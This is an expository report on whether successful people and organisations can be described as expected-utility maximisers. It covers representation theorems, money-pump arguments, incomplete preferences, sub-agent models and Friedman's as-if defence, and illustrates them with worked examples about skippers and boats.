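# Do skilled people and well-run organisations maximise expected utility?

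## What it means to say that someone maximises expected utility

Expected utility theory is an account of choice under uncertainty. Its rule is to list the possible outcomes of each option, weight the value of each outcome by its probability, add up the results, and choose the option with the highest total. Economists, statisticians and philosophers use the theory both as a standard for how people ought to choose and as a description of how they do choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), it is the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, which concerns the choice of means to whatever ends a person has.

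Much of what skilled people do doesn't look like maximising expected utility. An experienced nurse or shopkeeper mostly recognises a type of situation and responds in the usual way, and a well-run firm mostly follows its procedures. In this report, a "pattern of action" is a learned response, rule or routine that a type of situation triggers without anyone first comparing the expected utilities of the options. Whether the theory still describes these people and firms usefully depends a good deal on what we mean by saying that they maximise expected utility, so we need some definitions.

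### A skipper and a storm

Suppose a skipper must decide each morning whether to take passengers out. An option is something the agent can do, here sailing or staying ashore. An outcome is what the agent ends up with, described in enough detail to include everything the agent cares about. The possible outcomes here are a calm trip, a trip in a storm and a day ashore. If the skipper sails, the outcome depends on the weather. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability, and the skipper's credence that there will be a storm is 0.2. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. For this skipper, a calm trip has a utility of 10, a trip in a storm −30 and a day ashore 0.

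The expected utility of sailing is then 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−30) = 8 − 6 = +2. Staying ashore has an expected utility of 0, so the skipper sails. With these values, the skipper would be indifferent at a storm credence of 0.25, where the expected utility of sailing is 7.5 − 7.5 = 0, and would stay ashore at any higher credence.

The −30 is harder to understand than the credence, because it measures neither money nor pleasure. In the early twentieth century many economists held that preferences yield only a ranking of outcomes, which is not enough to calculate expected utility. The values 10, 0 and −5 give the same ranking as 10, 0 and −30, but with −5 for the storm the skipper would sail at a credence of 0.25 and well above it. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* recounts that the philosopher Frank Ramsey solved this problem in 1926 by using choices between gambles, a solution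 von Neumann later rediscovered. If the skipper is indifferent between a day ashore and a gamble with three chances in four of a calm trip and one in four of a storm, then the day ashore is three quarters of the way up a scale from the storm to the calm trip. With the storm at 0 and the calm trip at 1, the day ashore is 0.75. Multiplying each value by 40 and subtracting 30 gives the original numbers.

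Both sets of numbers describe the skipper's preferences equally well, because those preferences don't determine the zero or the unit of the scale. So two people who each have a utility of 10 aren't necessarily equally satisfied.

A second skipper has never assigned a number to anything and follows one rule: stay in if the barometer has fallen since dawn. If the chance of a storm in those waters is above one quarter when the barometer has fallen and below one quarter otherwise, this skipper may sail on exactly the same days as the first, in which case someone watching from the quay could not tell them apart.

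### What the two theorems establish

Representation theorems justify attributing utilities to the second skipper, though doing so may seem a stretch. A representation theorem is a proof that, if an agent's preferences obey certain axioms, an observer can describe the agent as maximising expected utility. Two of these theorems matter most.

In 1944 von Neumann and Morgenstern, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, considered an agent who ranks lotteries, meaning options whose outcomes come with stated probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out four axioms for such an agent:

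- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent who likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of them the agent prefers.

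Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always ranks lotteries by their expected utility.

Each of the axioms can be disputed. The encyclopedia entry gives an example against Completeness: it isn't clear that a person must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. Against Continuity, many people say they wouldn't accept any chance of death, however small, for ten dollars, but the same people would take the small risk of crossing a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

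The best-known problem concerns Independence, and the economist Maurice Allais raised it in 1953. In one version, one of a hundred tickets is drawn. Option one pays $2,400 whichever ticket it is. Option two pays nothing on one ticket, $2,500 on 33 tickets and $2,400 on the remaining 66. Many people choose the sure $2,400. If those 66 tickets instead pay nothing under both options, many of the same people switch to option two, although the two options still pay the same as each other on those tickets. No utility function for the sums of money fits both choices.

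Real decisions seldom come with stated probabilities. The statistician Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, a book that first appeared in 1954, did without them. His example is an omelette. Five good eggs are in the bowl and a sixth, possibly rotten, lies beside it. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. The egg's condition is the state of the world. What the cook ends up with (a six-egg omelette, no omelette at all, a five-egg omelette and a saucer to wash) is the consequence. An act, for Savage, is nothing more than a pairing of a consequence with each state. His axioms, or postulates, concern preferences among acts. In plain words:

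1. The agent's ranking of acts is complete and transitive.
2. When two acts have the same consequence in some states, those states make no difference to which act the agent prefers. This is the sure-thing principle, a close relative of Independence.
3. Learning which state obtains does not change the agent's ranking of consequences.
4. Which of two events the agent would rather stake a prize on does not depend on the prize.
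5. The agent is not indifferent between all acts.
6. States divide finely enough that altering an act on some small enough slice of them, however drastically, never overturns a strict preference.
7. If an act ranks no higher than any of the possible consequences of a second act, it ranks no higher than the second act itself, and likewise with the order reversed. Savage needed this for acts with infinitely many consequences.

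From these conditions, Savage derived both a unique probability function, which represents the agent's credences, and a utility function that is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. The agent ranks acts by the expected utility calculated from the two functions. Beliefs and preferences are coherent if they fit a single probability function and a single utility function in this way.

Savage infers a person's probabilities from their preferences. Suppose we offer someone a dollar if the egg they pick out of two turns out to be good. If they pick the brown egg, they think it is more likely to be good than the other, and we have learned this without asking them about probability.

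This strong result depends on a very demanding premise. Savage's agent has preferences over every possible pairing of consequences with states, including absurd ones. The encyclopedia gives the example of an act that leads to a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. No record of anyone's actual choices could cover more than a tiny fraction of these preferences.

Both theorems are about preferences and assume nothing about how the agent arrives at them, so the skipper with the barometer can satisfy the axioms as well as the one with the numbers. Neither proof shows that anyone has reason to obey the axioms. The usual argument for obeying them uses money pumps, which are series of trades that an agent would accept one by one but that together guarantee the agent a loss.

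### Three claims in one sentence

"The skipper maximises expected utility" can mean that the skipper calculates expected utilities. It can mean that the skipper has inner states that work as credences and utilities, with or without arithmetic. Or it can mean only that the skipper behaves as if they had such states. People on both sides of the argument switch between these meanings, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

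Hardly anyone argues that maximising expected utility generally means calculating it. *Rationality* (Blume and Easley 2007) calls the view that the mind runs a utility-maximising algorithm a straw man that critics like to attack. Taken to its logical extreme, Savage's theory has a person survey every possible policy for the rest of life and choose one now. Savage thought this "utterly ridiculous", and even a picnic or a game of chess is too much to plan that way. He proposed cutting the problem down to a "small world" in which the options can be compared. He could give no general criteria for choosing the small world, and said it was a matter of judgement and experience. His theory therefore doesn't explain how people choose what to consider, which may be a large part of skill.

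Calculation also takes time. If the first skipper loses half a unit of utility in daylight by working out the sum, then calculating and sailing scores 1.5, while simply sailing scores 2. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that the maximising principle specifies which act to choose but leaves open how to arrive at it, so habits and rules of thumb may themselves be efficient ways of maximising. This is right, but it doesn't explain how a person reliably finds the best act without working it out, a puzzle the textbook itself raises. An ideal agent sees all the implications of the evidence at once and has nothing to calculate, but whether a real skipper's barometer rule is a good one depends on where the skipper got it. Savage considered treating deliberation as a further act with its own benefits and drawbacks, but suspected that this would end in "fruitless and endless regression".

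The claim about inner states is more modest. Blume and Easley describe it as a refined version of everyday psychology. An investor believes that a share will cost more tomorrow, wants to be richer, and therefore buys. On this reading, something in the investor responds to evidence and something else registers what is at stake, and together they produce the choice without the investor having to multiply probabilities by utilities. Blume and Easley think that most economists rely on this view in practice, whatever they say they believe, because their explanations of markets appeal to people's motives.

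Economists often profess the third reading, the as-if description, which says that behaviour matches what a maximiser would do but makes no claim about how the behaviour comes about. The standard comparison is with a billiard player who sinks shots without knowing the physics. Savage leaned this way, at least on method, as he wanted to determine what a person prefers from the person's decisions and distrusted answers to introspective questions. The as-if claim is the easiest of the three to support, but it also implies the least.

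### What the description is for

How much the weakness of the as-if claim matters depends on what the model is used for. The expected utility sum and the barometer rule predict equally well whether the second skipper will sail tomorrow, as long as conditions don't change. However, Suppes (1981), in *The Limits of Rationality*, pointed out that the model has enough adjustable parameters to fit any momentary choice. If the skipper stays in on a fine day, the observer can always decide that storms were worth −60 that morning. The model becomes testable only when the observer holds the utilities and the method of forming credences steady over time. Suppes added that any serious test also needs a theory of error, since no one is perfectly constant.

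The fact that a choice maximises expected utility doesn't by itself explain why someone made it. The second skipper stayed in port because the barometer fell, not because the expected utility of sailing was negative. Utilities may still explain why the skipper has that rule, if whoever devised it had the losses from storms in mind, or if skippers with worse rules gave them up.

Advising people to maximise expected utility is different again, because advice need not describe how anyone behaves. Savage granted that his postulates make a crude theory of behaviour, and his main use for them was "to police my own decisions for consistency". Suppes likewise thought the normative model best suited to a group that faces a weighty decision, has extensive evidence to assess and does its computations openly. The danger is moving from advice to description without noticing. Blume and Easley complain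 that economics textbooks defend transitivity with a money pump and then treat real consumers' preferences as transitive. They write that a descriptive theory "is not science, but metaphysics" if it has no better grounds than that argument.

The hardest task is extending a description to new circumstances. Suppose a generous charter raises the value of a calm trip from 10 to 30. The first skipper's break-even credence in a storm rises from 0.25 to 0.5. On a morning when the barometer has fallen and the chance of a storm is 0.4, sailing now scores 0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 30 = +6, so the first skipper goes out, while the second stays in. Nothing in their years of identical behaviour revealed this difference. Blume and Easley make the general point that an observer who knows only that someone's choices over one collection of menus were consistent can infer nothing about a menu outside that collection.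 To extrapolate, the observer must assume that something in the agent stays fixed while the circumstances change, and so must give up some of the as-if description's neutrality about how choices come about.

### Success, and who is left to study

This report is about successful people and organisations, so it needs a definition of success. By the theory's own standard, an agent does well by choosing the option with the highest expected utility, given the agent's own credences and utilities. An agent can meet that standard and still fail badly. A skipper who puts the chance of a storm at 0.01 on mornings when it is really 0.4 is coherent and expects 9.6 from each trip, but at the true frequency each trip is worth −6. Success therefore has to mean something that others can check, such as passengers landed safely, patients who recover, or profit over a period of years. It must also be judged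 over many decisions, because a good choice can turn out badly. Sailing when the chance of a storm is 0.2 is a good choice by the first skipper's values, but one such trip in five still runs into a storm.

Even a long record of success can mislead if researchers can study only those who succeeded. Suppose that 1,000 skippers sail every morning regardless of the barometer, and that each trip carries a 2 per cent chance of losing the boat. After a hundred trips, about 133 boats are still afloat. Their skippers can truthfully tell a researcher that they ignore the barometer and have never regretted it, but the researcher will not hear from the roughly 867 who lost their boats.

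The same filter can also bias the evidence towards the opposite conclusion. Blume and Easley find it reasonable to assume that traders in financial markets handle probabilities well, because they suppose that those who don't will either soon be gone or be too few to move prices. They add that this is an empirical claim to test against market data. If it is true, coherence among the surviving traders would show what the market removes, but not how the survivors make decisions. Whichever conclusion the filter favours, the useful comparison is with everyone who started out.

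The question is whether people and organisations that succeed through patterns of action still have, in some useful sense, coherent credences and utilities by which they choose. The best argument that they do is that a pattern which keeps working in a changing world must respond to how likely things are and how much they matter. A probability function and a utility function describe that response compactly, for thousands of habits at once, and show how behaviour should change when the odds or the stakes do. The best argument against is that the theorems guarantee such functions only for agents with complete and orderly preferences over options that nobody has ever considered. An observer who fits the functions to an already known rule learns nothing new about the person who follows it, and the functions don't explain how that person came to notice the falling barometer.

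## Whether avoiding sure losses requires coherent preferences

Many writers use money pumps to argue that successful agents must be coherent. They say that anyone whose preferences break the axioms can be led into a sure loss. Effective people and organisations don't keep taking sure losses, so their preferences must obey the axioms, and by the representation theorems they choose as if they were maximising expected utility. If this argument works, we can infer coherence from success without studying how a skilled person thinks.

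### The dean's three contracts

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, illustrates the idea with a university appointment in 1955. The dean has three contracts: A is a full professorship at $5,000, B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, since each time the better title costs her only $500. But she prefers C to A, because C pays $1,000 more. Anyone who follows the simple rule "take the better title unless the other job pays at least $1,000 more" will have these preferences.

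The candidate starts with A. She pays the dean $20 to exchange it for C, which she prefers. She then pays another $20 to exchange C for B, and a third $20 to exchange B for A. She now holds the contract she started with and is $60 poorer, and the dean can begin again. If her preferences stayed the same, 84 rounds would cost her more than a year's salary. No utility function fits these preferences, because A would need a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A.

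A candidate who knows what the dean is planning can protect herself by reasoning backwards. She sees that if she holds B, she will pay to get A back. Trading C for B would therefore leave her with A and three fees paid, and she would rather keep C. So she trades only once, from A to C, and ends up with a contract she prefers to her original one.

Foresight doesn't help her against a better-designed scheme. Suppose the dean lets her pay $20 now to keep A, with no further offers. If she refuses, he will offer her B, and if she refuses that too, he will offer her C. She reasons backwards again. Faced with a choice between A and C, she would take C. Refusing B would therefore leave her with C, so she would accept B. Refusing to pay would therefore leave her with B, and she prefers A to B even after paying $20. So she pays $20 to keep a contract she could have kept for free by refusing all three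 offers. Gustafsson and the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz had already argued for a money pump that defeats foresight in *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (2020).

The candidate could deny that anything has gone wrong. Perhaps she likes exchanging contracts, or regards "A after a long meeting" as a different outcome from "A". With enough relabelling of outcomes, her choices fit a utility function. Carlsmith (2022), in *On expected utility*, thinks this defence offers little comfort. Someone who has paid to trade an apple for an orange, the orange for a pear and the pear for an apple can claim to enjoy the trading itself. If that isn't true, they have still lost the money, even if the claim saves them from being called irrational.

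Much of the recent debate comes from people who want to predict how very capable AI systems will behave, though the arguments concern agents of any kind. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, gives the broadest version of the argument. His examples include a diner who pays a penny to swap mushroom pizza for pineapple, then onion, then mushroom again, and Steve Omohundro's traveller, who always prefers another of three cities and wastes a lot of time in taxis. Yudkowsky holds that a large family of theorems generalises these cases. For each way agents can defeat their own purposes, those that avoid it meet some consistency condition, and agents that meet all these conditions behave as if they had probabilities and utilities. He claims only that they behave this way, not that they actually represent probabilities and utilities, and he grants that perfect coherence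 usually takes too much computation.

### What the theorems take for granted

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected in 2023 that no such theorem exists. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage assume Completeness and aren't about losses. Dutch book arguments show that a bookmaker can devise a set of bets guaranteed to lose for anyone whose credences break the rules of probability, but they constrain only credences, not preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest. Roughly, a policy is dominated if another does better in some circumstances and worse in none, and the theorem concludes that a policy avoids this only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities. But this theorem also assumes complete and transitive preferences.

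Money pumps are meant to support the axioms themselves, but they rest on debatable assumptions about how people choose in a sequence of decisions, so they are not theorems. Thornley also points out that Gustafsson's pumps for Transitivity, Independence and Continuity assume that the agent's preferences are complete. If no pump shows that preferences must be complete, the arguments for the other three axioms are much weaker.

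Gustafsson finds only something close to a money pump for continuity, and Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, explains why. Someone who would never accept any risk of a terrible outcome, however small, will pay a penny to remove that risk, whether it is 10 per cent or one in a billion. That may be a poor use of a penny, but it isn't a sure loss, because the person gets a little safety in return.

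Completeness is also the axiom that ordinary experience most easily contradicts. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026) quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann, who called it "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms of utility theory. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, say that incomplete preferences are ubiquitous in everyday life, and complain that orthodox theory offers no advice to people who have them.

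We can distinguish a gap in someone's preferences from indifference by slightly improving one of the options. A person who is indifferent between two identical ten-dollar notes will take whichever one comes with an extra penny. But a person who can't choose between two careers usually still can't choose when one of them offers an extra ten dollars a year. If a small improvement doesn't settle the choice, the person wasn't indifferent, and their preferences are incomplete.

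### A yacht, a ketch and a set of new sails

Suppose a skipper owns a fast yacht with new sails (A+) and prefers it to the same yacht with its old sails (A). The skipper can't rank either A+ or A against a slow, roomy ketch (B).

A skipper owns a yacht with new sails. Someone offers a ketch for it, and the skipper agrees, having no preference against the swap. Someone then offers the same yacht, now with old sails, for the ketch. The skipper has no preference against this swap either and agrees again. The skipper has now lost the new sails and gained nothing in return, although neither swap went against any preference.

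But the skipper's preferences didn't require both swaps. The skipper can avoid the loss by never choosing an option worse than one already passed up. Having given up A+ for the ketch, the skipper then refuses A and keeps the ketch. Following this rule doesn't mean giving up anything the skipper prefers, because the skipper doesn't prefer A to the ketch.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, turns this idea into a formal rule and proves that it works. An agent who follows the rule looks ahead over the available plans, sets aside those that are worse than others, and avoids any that was already worse than another acceptable plan at an earlier stage. Petersen distinguishes losses that an agent's preferences compel it to accept from losses that they merely permit, such as the skipper's loss of the sails. Safety from the second kind is more demanding, and the rule prevents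 both. The proofs also cover cases where the agent is uncertain about what will happen.

The guarantee holds only if the preferences contain no cycle with a strict preference in it. The skipper meets this condition but the dean's candidate doesn't, and real people may often resemble the candidate. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), an experimental paper on choice under uncertainty, reports that incompleteness and intransitivity occur together in its data. It adds that the standard models drop either completeness or transitivity but keep the other, so nobody has yet tested a model that drops both. A person with gaps in their preferences can therefore be safe, but is still open to the dean's scheme if those preferences also contain such cycles.

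The rule also makes the skipper's choices harder to interpret. On an ordinary day, the skipper might choose either the ketch or the yacht with old sails, but after giving up the new sails, the skipper will always keep the ketch. An observer who doesn't know the history will think the skipper is inconsistent or has changed taste. Forced choices can similarly make a fully rational person look only partly rational. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that the data used to train AI systems on human preferences generally come from people who have to pick one of two answers and aren't allowed to say that they can't compare them.

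Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens go further in defence of such people in *Small amendment arguments* (2025). They work out exactly which conditions of rationality allow a small improvement to reveal incomplete preferences. They conclude that the test need not show any obstacle to rational choice, and suggest that it arguably reveals a problem only if the underlying preferences are complete.

### A pump against gaps

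Gustafsson thinks that Completeness can still be defended with a more elaborate money pump. Suppose the skipper now owns the yacht with old sails and still can't rank it against the ketch, and a difference of $10 or $20 either way wouldn't change that. An exploiter announces four offers in advance, and once the skipper accepts one, no more follow.

1. Pay $10 and keep the yacht.
2. Pay $20 and keep the yacht.
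3. Swap the yacht for the ketch.
4. Swap the yacht for the ketch and pay $10 as well.

A skipper who refuses all four offers keeps the yacht for nothing. Gustafsson argues that a rational skipper with this gap will nevertheless pay at the start. The skipper's preferences don't rule out taking the ketch and paying $10 at the last offer. Refusing the free swap before it therefore risks paying $10 for the same ketch, and can't lead to anything the skipper prefers to the ketch, so the cautious choice is to swap. Given that, the skipper's earlier choice is between paying $20 for the yacht and ending up with the ketch, and the skipper might do either. Refusing to pay $10 at the start therefore risks paying $20 for the yacht, and can't lead to anything the skipper prefers to the yacht less $10, so the cautious skipper pays the $10.

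The reasoning is valid, but it requires the skipper to be oddly cautious and pay $10 to avoid a mistake they are able not to make. The skipper could instead decide to keep the yacht and refuse every offer, which would cost nothing and go against none of their preferences.

Gustafsson's answer relies on a principle he calls decision-tree separability, which holds that only the options still open should bear on a choice. An earlier plan, or a better option already passed up, therefore gives the skipper no reason to refuse the ketch at the last offer. So the skipper can't count on refusing it, or at least wouldn't be irrational to accept it. Gustafsson adds that the case for caution doesn't depend on how confident the skipper is about the later choice, so it applies even if the skipper is certain.

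The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* makes the obvious objection that people remember their decisions and can act on them. Petersen's rule uses memory like this and so violates separability. Rabinowicz had examined the same way of avoiding money pumps in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000). He agreed that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser, someone who makes a plan and sticks to it, but denied that rationality requires resoluteness. He also questioned whether being exploitable necessarily proves irrationality.

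The dispute about rationality matters less to the study of successful people than to philosophy. Even if Gustafsson is right that a perfectly rational agent ignores its past choices, effective people may not. People with practised patterns of action are good at keeping to a rule when their current options don't settle what to do. A skipper who never goes back to something worse than what she gave up is protected from sure losses, whatever philosophers conclude about her reasons. Bales cites Thornley's objection but suspects that the money pump for Completeness does succeed when the purpose is to model behaviour rather than to find out whether an agent decides by maximising expected utility.

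Incomplete preferences do cause other trouble when gambles are involved. Suppose a coin toss decided which of two envelopes holds the deeds to the yacht and which holds the deeds to the ketch, and the left envelope also contains $10. Whichever way the coin fell, the skipper is comparing one boat plus $10 with the other boat and can't rank them, so either envelope seems acceptable. Yet the left envelope gives an even chance of the yacht plus $10 or the ketch plus $10, while the right gives an even chance of the yacht or the ketch alone. Judged by those chances, the left is plainly better. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that the skipper must prefer the left envelope.

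Lederman (2023) proves a related result in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*. An agent with sufficiently rich incomplete preferences must give up either Independence or the seemingly obvious principle that anyone who prefers one gamble to another must prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. The two results show that a person with incomplete preferences needs a different theory of risk, and that every such theory will have some surprising feature, but neither shows that such a person must suffer a sure loss.

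### Sub-agents who can say no

In a 2019 essay, *Why Subagents?*, the AI researcher John Wentworth proposed another way to model a gap, which is to treat the agent as a committee. Each member, or sub-agent, has an ordinary utility function and can veto any trade. Suppose one of the skipper's sub-agents cares only about speed and another only about comfort. The first vetoes swapping the yacht for the ketch, and the second vetoes swapping the ketch for the yacht, so the skipper keeps whichever boat is already at the mooring. No single utility function over boats describes this behaviour, yet nobody can use a series of trades to leave the skipper without the new sails, because a sub-agent vetoes the first swap.

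*An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* proves that, under suitable conditions, a family of utility functions, comparable to a committee, can represent incomplete preferences. An agent with complete preferences would need only one utility function.

Wentworth later changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell argue that the committee wastes opportunities because its members could do better by making a contract with each other. In a made-up case, a coin toss decides which of two offers the skipper receives. One would give the speed sub-agent 10 units and take 1 from the comfort sub-agent, and the other would do the reverse. If each sub-agent has a veto, the skipper refuses either offer and both sub-agents get nothing. If they agree beforehand to let either offer through, each can expect to gain 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 units.

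The contract makes the skipper behave like someone who trades speed against comfort at a steady rate, which here could be anything between one to ten and ten to one. As more offers appear, further contracts narrow this range. *Why Not Subagents?* concludes that, as long as the system ends up making undominated choices, its preferences will almost surely not stay strongly incomplete.

Petersen denies that this follows. His rule compares whole plans, so a skipper who uses it would accept the coin-toss offers from the outset, without acquiring a new preference between speed and comfort. He compares the skipper to a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it preferred hay all along. He also proves that, in some cases where the agent doesn't foresee all its future choices, the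 gaps never all close. If no new options appear, none of them close, and if new options do appear, there is a permanent limit to how many can close.

A critic commenting on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* replied that the rule merely makes the agent complete all its preferences at the first step. This is partly right, because once an agent that can foresee its choices has picked a plan, an observer can describe everything it does from then on with a complete ranking. But the observer couldn't have known the ranking in advance, because several rankings were equally compatible with the agent's preferences before it picked the plan. The ranking therefore describes the path the agent takes but doesn't explain why it took that path rather than another.

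The contract also requires the sub-agents to know roughly which offers are coming and how likely they are. A person with a settled trade may know this well enough, but someone deciding whether to leave that trade probably doesn't.

### An economy with no utility function

Anna Salamon offers a different kind of counterexample in *Is "VNM-agent" one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?*, where a "VNM-agent" is one that maximises the expected value of a fixed utility function. She observes that an economy seems to get better and better at producing what people want, even though it has no fixed utility function, because people with different goals keep gaining and losing money and influence. She adds that an economy violates Independence, a point she credits to the mathematician Scott Garrabrant.

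Suppose a town has two people with $100 each. One spends everything on boats and the other on orchards, so half the town's money goes on boats. Now add a small chance of a flood, which the boat-lover dreads, so she spends $40 on defences. If the flood never comes, she has $60 left and her neighbour still has $100, so boats get 37.5 per cent of the remaining money. The town's priorities in a year without a flood have changed only because a flood was possible, which independence rules out for a single agent.

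Salamon calls the economy only a "maybe-example". She knows of no mathematics that explains how an economy protects itself from invaders, thieves and people who would capture its central bank, or how a utility maximiser would keep new goals from taking over its own parts. In her view, the two are about equally unexplained. Each person in the town may also be a utility maximiser. The example suggests that something can grow more capable without being coherent as a whole, but it doesn't show that its members can do without coherence.

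### Losses that somebody has to inflict

Bales argues, on more practical grounds, that being immune to exploitation that never happens has no benefit. For the dean's scheme to work, the dean has to know the candidate's preferences, want to take advantage of them, and control the contracts. Most working people never meet anyone in that position. Those who do take advantage of them usually use other means, which even perfectly coherent preferences don't protect against. Fraudsters give people false information, employers use economic power, and well-informed investors profit from ignorant ones.

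Making preferences coherent also takes time that a person could spend learning more about the stock market or the weather. Acting as if maximising expected utility over a finely described world is computationally intractable, so anyone can at best approximate it. Bales suggests that a more sophisticated agent may find the axioms harder to satisfy, because it makes finer distinctions and so has more preferences that can conflict.

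Bales mentions company boards as evidence. If three directors rank three proposals in different orders, majority voting can favour X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. Boards still decide by majority vote in highly competitive markets, so presumably these cycles do little harm, or voting has benefits that outweigh the harm. Bales presents this as only suggestive, which seems right. The example shows that a board's voting rule can produce cycles, but not how often this happens on real boards, or whether the boards with cycles fare worse.

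Defenders of coherence have a good reply, which is that inconsistent preferences can waste resources even when nobody is exploiting them. Yudkowsky describes someone who starts with 8 apples and 1 orange, trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then trades one orange for 2 apples and another for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she has lost 3 apples, though she could have made the trades with three honest greengrocers who didn't know of each other. She lost the apples because she valued oranges at different rates on different occasions.

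His hospital example has higher stakes. An administrator with a fixed budget wants to save as many lives as possible and doesn't care about money for its own sake. A liver transplant would cost $1,000,000 and save one life, while a dialysis machine would cost $100,000 and save three. If the administrator buys the transplant and turns down the machine, buying the machine instead would save two more lives and leave $900,000 to spend. In general, if no single price per life fits the administrator's choices, some rearrangement of the same budget would save more people, though there are exceptions for projects too large to fit the budget.

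The administrator doesn't need to have a price in mind. Yudkowsky allows that he might find the thought taboo and just keep adjusting the budget until he can't see how to save anyone else. If he does this well, his choices will fit some price, even though he never used one. This is the strongest support that the sure-loss argument gives to an as-if description of skilled practice, because inconsistent choices would save fewer people even if no swindler exploited them.

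Bales recognises that events alone can lead an incoherent agent into loss. He thinks this justifies immunity only to the losses that are likely to arise naturally, whereas an adversary could target any exploitable preference. How much immunity an agent then needs depends on how often its decisions involve the same resource. A hospital makes thousands of decisions that draw on one budget, so inconsistent prices add up, and money saved in one department can be spent in another. A person chooses a career or a spouse only a few times, and the two choices share no budget that would let the person correct an odd choice in one through the other.

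Some writers take a position between full coherence and none. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that rational agency doesn't require one utility function for everything, and that preferences can be coherent locally, within a particular task. Bales proposes that agents may approximately maximise expected utility in the situations they meet most often or where exploitation is most likely. On either view, a skipper who runs charters every week should value an hour's delay at about the same amount of fuel on Tuesday as on Friday, because inconsistent trade-offs waste both fuel and time, but can go a lifetime without ranking the yacht against the ketch.

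## What it shows when expected utility fits a person's behaviour

If a skipper trades fuel against time at a steady rate, some set of credences and utilities will fit the skipper's choices. Finding such a fit doesn't establish what the skipper believes and wants, because quite different credences and utilities can fit the same choices. An observer with enough freedom in describing outcomes can also fit any behaviour.

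### The expert billiard player

In 1948 Savage and the economist Milton Friedman used expected utility to explain why the same people buy insurance and gamble. If each extra dollar is worth less to someone than the last, insurance makes sense but a fair bet doesn't. Friedman and Savage proposed a utility curve on which each extra dollar is worth less than the last at some levels of wealth and more at others, so one person could do both. They expected readers to object that nobody consults such a curve before gambling. They answered that people choose as if they calculated expected utilities and knew the odds, and that the only way to test this claim is to see whether it predicts people's choices well enough for the purpose at hand (quoted at length in Starmer 2004, *Friedman's Risky Methodology*).

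Friedman and Savage compared these people to an expert billiard player, and Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, made the comparison famous. We could predict the player's shots very well by assuming that he knows the equations of motion and judges every angle exactly by eye. Nobody believes that players actually do this. Friedman was confident in the prediction because he thought a player who couldn't somehow reach much the same result wouldn't be an expert.

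A critic writing for Evonomics called this argument circular and said we learn nothing about billiard players from the comparison. The charge of circularity is partly right. We call people experts because their shots go in, so it's no discovery that their shots resemble shots that go in. But physics also gives the right angle for a shot that nobody has seen the player attempt, because everyone agrees what the player is trying to do and physicists worked out the equations without watching him. An observer of the skipper usually has neither advantage, and has to infer the skipper's aims and beliefs from the same choices that those aims and beliefs are supposed to explain.

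The comparison also works only for very good players. Assuming that a beginner will play perfect shots leads to bad predictions, and assuming that the ball could go anywhere might work better. Even with two experts, assuming perfect shots doesn't help predict who will win, because that depends on the shots they miss. Similarly, in business, people often get rich by taking an opportunity that others overlooked, and a model in which everyone already takes the best option can't predict who they will be.

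Lehtinen (2013), in *Three kinds of ‘as-if’ claims*, distinguishes accurate assumptions, which describe behaviour correctly, from realistic ones, which identify its causes. A billiard player doesn't calculate trajectories, but he may shoot as if he did, and asking him what he was thinking won't settle whether he shoots that way. In Lehtinen's own models of elections, voters do pages of statistical reasoning that no real voter has ever done. But real voters do respond to the factors that this reasoning combines. In an example he takes from the political scientist Anthony Downs, a voter prefers the Right party to the Centre and the Centre to the Left, but thinks the Right has little chance of winning. This voter is more likely to switch to the Centre if they abhor the Left than if they see little difference between the Left and the Centre.

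So a model can misdescribe the calculations behind a choice and still correctly identify what influences it. Lehtinen adds that an as-if claim never explains by itself why the behaviour matches the model. Explaining the match takes a further argument, such as Friedman's claim that competition removes firms that stray too far from maximum profit.

### From plausible axioms to actual choices

Friedman and Savage had little direct evidence that people maximise expected utility. In 1952 they offered some indirect evidence: the axioms are so plausible that readers would agree they wouldn't deliberately violate them. Friedman and Savage took this as some reason to think that people tend to avoid flagrant violations.

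Starmer objects that a person can accept a principle and still break it. Savage did so himself when he first saw Allais's gambles, making the usual pair of choices and violating his own sure-thing principle. On reflection he kept the principle and changed one of the choices. This makes sense if the axioms are meant to correct decisions, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to infer how people behave from the principles they find convincing.

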